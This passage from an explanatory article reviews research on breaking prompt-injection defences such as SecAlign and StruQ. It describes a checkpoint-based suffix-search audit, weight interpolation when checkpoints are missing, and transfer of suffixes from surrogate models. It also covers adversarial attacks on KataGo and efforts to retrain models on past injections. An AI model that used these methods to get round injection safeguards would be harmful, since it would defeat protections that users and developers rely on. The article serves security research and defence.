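The last two columns give the fairest comparison because both searches take the same number of steps. The audit's advantage for SecAlign is still 52 to 76 points. For StruQ on Mistral, direct search had already broken the defence.

The audit also outperformed direct search across different injected instructions and with another search method. On 20 prompts that each had a different injected instruction, the audit succeeded on 80% and direct search on 15%. With BEAST, a search method that uses no gradients, the rates were 80% and 0%. The gain was smaller on a model fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests, where the audit raised the success rate from 56% to 68%.

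An attacker who plants text on a web page usually doesn't know what the user will ask. Yang and colleagues therefore also searched for a single suffix that worked on ten prompts, then tried it on 198 others. Against SecAlign, it succeeded on 75% to 90% of the new prompts, depending on the model, while direct search with as many steps never got above 3.5%. Longer suffixes did worse. Going from 20 tokens to 30 lowered the success rate on Llama from 75.3% to 45.5%. The longer suffix still worked on all ten training prompts but had overfitted to them, much as I-FGSM overfits to a surrogate.

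### Why the checkpoints help

Fine-tuning lowers the probability of the attacker's output a little at a time. If $\ell$ is the fine-tuning loss and $\eta$ the learning rate, one training step changes the attacker's objective by approximately

$$f(s;\theta_{i+1}) - f(s;\theta_i) \approx -\eta\, \nabla_\theta f(s;\theta_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_i)$$

The defence trains the model against obeying injections, so the two gradients should point in similar directions, and $f$ falls. Between neighbouring checkpoints, the fall is small enough that a few token swaps can make up for it. A search that starts from scratch on the finished model has to make up for the whole fall at once. Yang and colleagues call this argument a heuristic. It assumes that the best suffix changes smoothly as the parameters change, but a suffix made of whole tokens can only change in jumps.

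Their attention analysis gives some direct evidence. Attention weights measure how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. The researchers gave the finished model the suffix found at each checkpoint and measured how much attention went to the user's request and how much to the injected text. Suffixes from the first few checkpoints had little effect on attention. Those from about step 10 to step 50 of fine-tuning, where the search also spent most of its steps, moved attention sharply towards the injected text. Later suffixes kept it there.

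So a suffix can become more effective against the finished model before the search uses that model. But the averages include only successful attacks, and they don't show that the shift in attention caused the success.

The choice of checkpoints also matters. Yang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing them: spacing them evenly, favouring early steps, using changes in the training loss (much like the rule in gray-box adversarial training), and keeping those where the training gradient is large.

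| Checkpoints used | Number | Success rate | Average search steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 898 | 100% | 4,228 |
| Every 10th | 91 | 95% | 4,037 |
| Every 50th | 19 | 65% | 4,676 |
| All up to step 30, then every 10th | 118 | 100% | 3,708 |
| Loss changed by at least 0.005 | 124 | 100% | 3,754 |
| Gradient size at least 0.1 | 64 | 100% | 2,033 |
| Gradient size at least 0.4 | 19 | 50% | 1,721 |
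| Gradient size at least 0.6 | 5 | 20% | 798 |

*Results for Llama 3 8B with SecAlign on 20 prompts, from Yang and colleagues. The loss rule also adds a checkpoint after 50 steps without a large change.*

The gradient rule halves the computation without losing any successes. At three seconds a step, 2,033 steps take about 1.7 hours per prompt on one A100 graphics processor. The rule's advantage seems to be speed, though, because when both methods used 19 checkpoints, even spacing succeeded on 13 of the 20 prompts and the gradient rule on 10. With too few checkpoints, the model changes so much between them that the suffix found on one is no longer a useful starting point for the next.

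Extra steps and better starting points alone don't explain the result. Starting GCG on the finished model from a suffix that had already worked there on a *different* prompt raised the success rate only from 6% to 16%. Three published improvements to the search reached 16% at most.

### Attackers who don't have the checkpoints

Developers rarely publish their fine-tuning checkpoints, so the audit could find weaknesses that no outsider can exploit. Yang and colleagues answer this objection with two experiments.

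In the first, the attacker has the parameters of the undefended model, $\theta_0$, and of the finished one, $\theta_C$, and mixes them to make artificial checkpoints:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta_C, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

With 51 such mixtures between Llama 3 8B and its SecAlign version, the attack succeeded on 18 of 20 prompts. It took 1,205 steps on average, fewer than it needed with the real checkpoints for the same success rate. The attack therefore seems to need a gradual path between the two models but not the actual training history. A developer who has deleted the checkpoints could still run the audit, and so could anyone else if both models are public. An attacker can't do this to a model available only as an online service.

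In the second experiment, the attacker fine-tunes a surrogate model with a public defence, runs the audit on it, and applies the resulting suffix to a model that someone else has released. A suffix made on Llama 3 8B with SecAlign succeeded on 63.9% of prompts against Meta-SecAlign-8B, which is Llama 3.1 8B with a newer version of the defence. Five more search steps using the target's parameters raised the rate to 78.3%. Suffixes from direct search on the same surrogate transferred 0% of the time, and 5,000 more steps on the target didn't help.

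However, the surrogate and the target were closely related. Suffixes made on Mistral and Qwen surrogates never worked on the Meta model. The experiment is good evidence about public defences on public model families, but it provides little evidence about a private model of unknown origin.

Companies often build private models by fine-tuning public ones. *One Leak Away* (2025) studied attackers who know only the pretrained model that a company fine-tuned. Small classifiers used the pretrained model's internal activations to predict whether a jailbreak would work on an unseen fine-tuned version, with about 75% accuracy or more for versions of Llama 2. Katzir and Elovici had called such predictions practically impossible for image classifiers.

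Printing one word is also an easy goal for an attacker. In Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a password token of about 65 characters was much harder to extract from a model than a passport number of at most ten. The audit's attacks might therefore succeed less often if they had to produce long outputs. Still, the defences are weak, since two later groups broke them without using checkpoints.

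### The same idea in Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, had already used successive checkpoints to attack KataGo, the strongest public program for the board game Go. They trained a second network, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. An untrained network loses almost every game to a strong opponent and so has little to learn from, so the adversary began against an early, weak checkpoint and moved to a later one each time it won more than half its games. KataGo's developers publish its whole training history, so any outsider could do this.

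After 11 checkpoints, the adversary faced the newest network with more and more search, so KataGo examined more positions before each move. The finished adversary won all 1,048 test games against the newest network without search, and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it play well above the level of the best humans. It won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. Amateurs can easily beat the adversary because it plays poor Go apart from this trick.

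Wang and colleagues' attacks changed more over successive checkpoints than those in the language-model audit of SecAlign. A version of their adversary that beat the first checkpoint did badly against later ones, and they concluded that different checkpoints have different weaknesses. Their checkpoints were also much further apart. The first was a small network from early in training, while all the SecAlign checkpoints came from one short fine-tuning run.

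### Plain transfer between language models

Without checkpoints or a closely related surrogate, the simplest option is to make a suffix on one language model and try it on another. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that GCG suffixes transferred widely, even to commercial models. Meade, Patel and Reddy tested this on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) and found no consistent transfer. They used the same combinations of surrogates as Zou and colleagues, and measured how much a suffix increased the share of harmful responses.

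For three of the models, from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families, the average increase in harmful responses was zero. Suffixes didn't even transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Part of the reason is that direct attacks on such models were also weak. Suffixes made on the 13B version raised its own rate of harmful responses by only four percentage points on average, which left little to transfer. Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

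The models that resisted attacks best were trained on preferences between responses, while models trained only to imitate good responses were much easier to attack. SecAlign also trains on preferences and StruQ on imitation, and direct search was less effective against SecAlign than against StruQ on all three models.

Later work tries to explain when transfer happens. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer if it is strong on the surrogate and if the two models have similar internal representations of prompts. An attacker can increase the similarity by training the surrogate on the target's harmless responses. This fits the finding that attacks transferred between two Llama models but not to Mistral or Qwen. According to the paper, weak automatic judges of harmfulness also overstate transfer, which may have inflated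 some early results. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the same question statistically, using 10,000 suffixes per model.

Attacks that people write by hand can transfer much better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models. The organizers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5.

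Participants could adapt an attack from one model to another, so these rates may overstate how well unmodified attacks transfer. But many attacks failed when the organizers repeated them on the same model, so some of the apparent loss in transfer is due to chance. The difference between strong and weak sources is still large. A developer who tests a robust model only with attacks found on weaker ones could easily conclude that it is immune. Similarly, perturbations from an ordinary network barely affect an adversarially trained image classifier.

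Attacks transfer more reliably between two versions of one model, and can even work better than direct attacks. Google DeepMind researchers tried three attacks against eight defences for Gemini 2.0. In eight of the 24 combinations, injections developed on the undefended model worked better against the defended model than injections developed on the defended model itself. The researchers suspect that something like gradient masking is the cause.

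### Training new versions on old attacks

Some developers train new models on attacks that beat earlier ones. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the clearest account. The company trained a language model to find prompt injections that work on the agent in its Atlas browser. It trains updated versions of the agent on these injections, prioritising those that currently succeed. In December 2025, OpenAI said it had released one resulting checkpoint to all Atlas users. The post does not report attack success rates before and after this training.

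Google used a similar procedure for Gemini 2.5. Its researchers generated thousands of successful injections automatically, paired them with responses that ignored the injection, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. Anthropic rewards Claude during training for refusing injections in simulated web pages, but the injections need not have worked on earlier models. The organizers of the 2026 competition gave each participating company the attacks on its models.

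Newer models are more robust. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 50.7% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% on Opus 4.8. In July 2026 Anthropic reported further gains for Opus 5. These comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from training on old attacks, because the models differ in many other ways.

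KataGo provides a cleaner test. In December 2022 its developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in the middle of the ring attack. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used a little search. But after more training against the hardened networks, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, using a variation of the ring attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new adversary, using a different attack, won 91% of games against a network from the end of 2023, which had trained on ring-attack positions for longer.

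In a small retraining test, Yang and colleagues added suffixes from the audit to 30 prompts, fine-tuned the SecAlign version of Llama 3 on them, and repeated the audit on 20 other prompts. The audit's success rate fell from 100% to 50%. When they trained on suffixes from direct search instead, it fell only to 85%, so stronger attacks made better training data. The injected instruction was the same in training and testing, which probably made the defence look more general than it is.

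Google's researchers say that testing Gemini 2.5 only with old injections, made on Gemini 2.0, would have led them to overestimate its robustness. A set of 1,799 prompts containing these injections succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5. When the researchers ran their attacks afresh on Gemini 2.5, the best one succeeded 94.6% of the time in a task involving calendar entries. The 18% and 94.6% figures come from different tasks, so they are not directly comparable.

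The new training lowered attack success rates by an average of 47 points compared with Gemini 2.0, across three attacks and two tasks. In the calendar task, though, a simple warning in the prompt against revealing private information was far more effective. It cut the best attack's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, which lacked the new training, and to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5.
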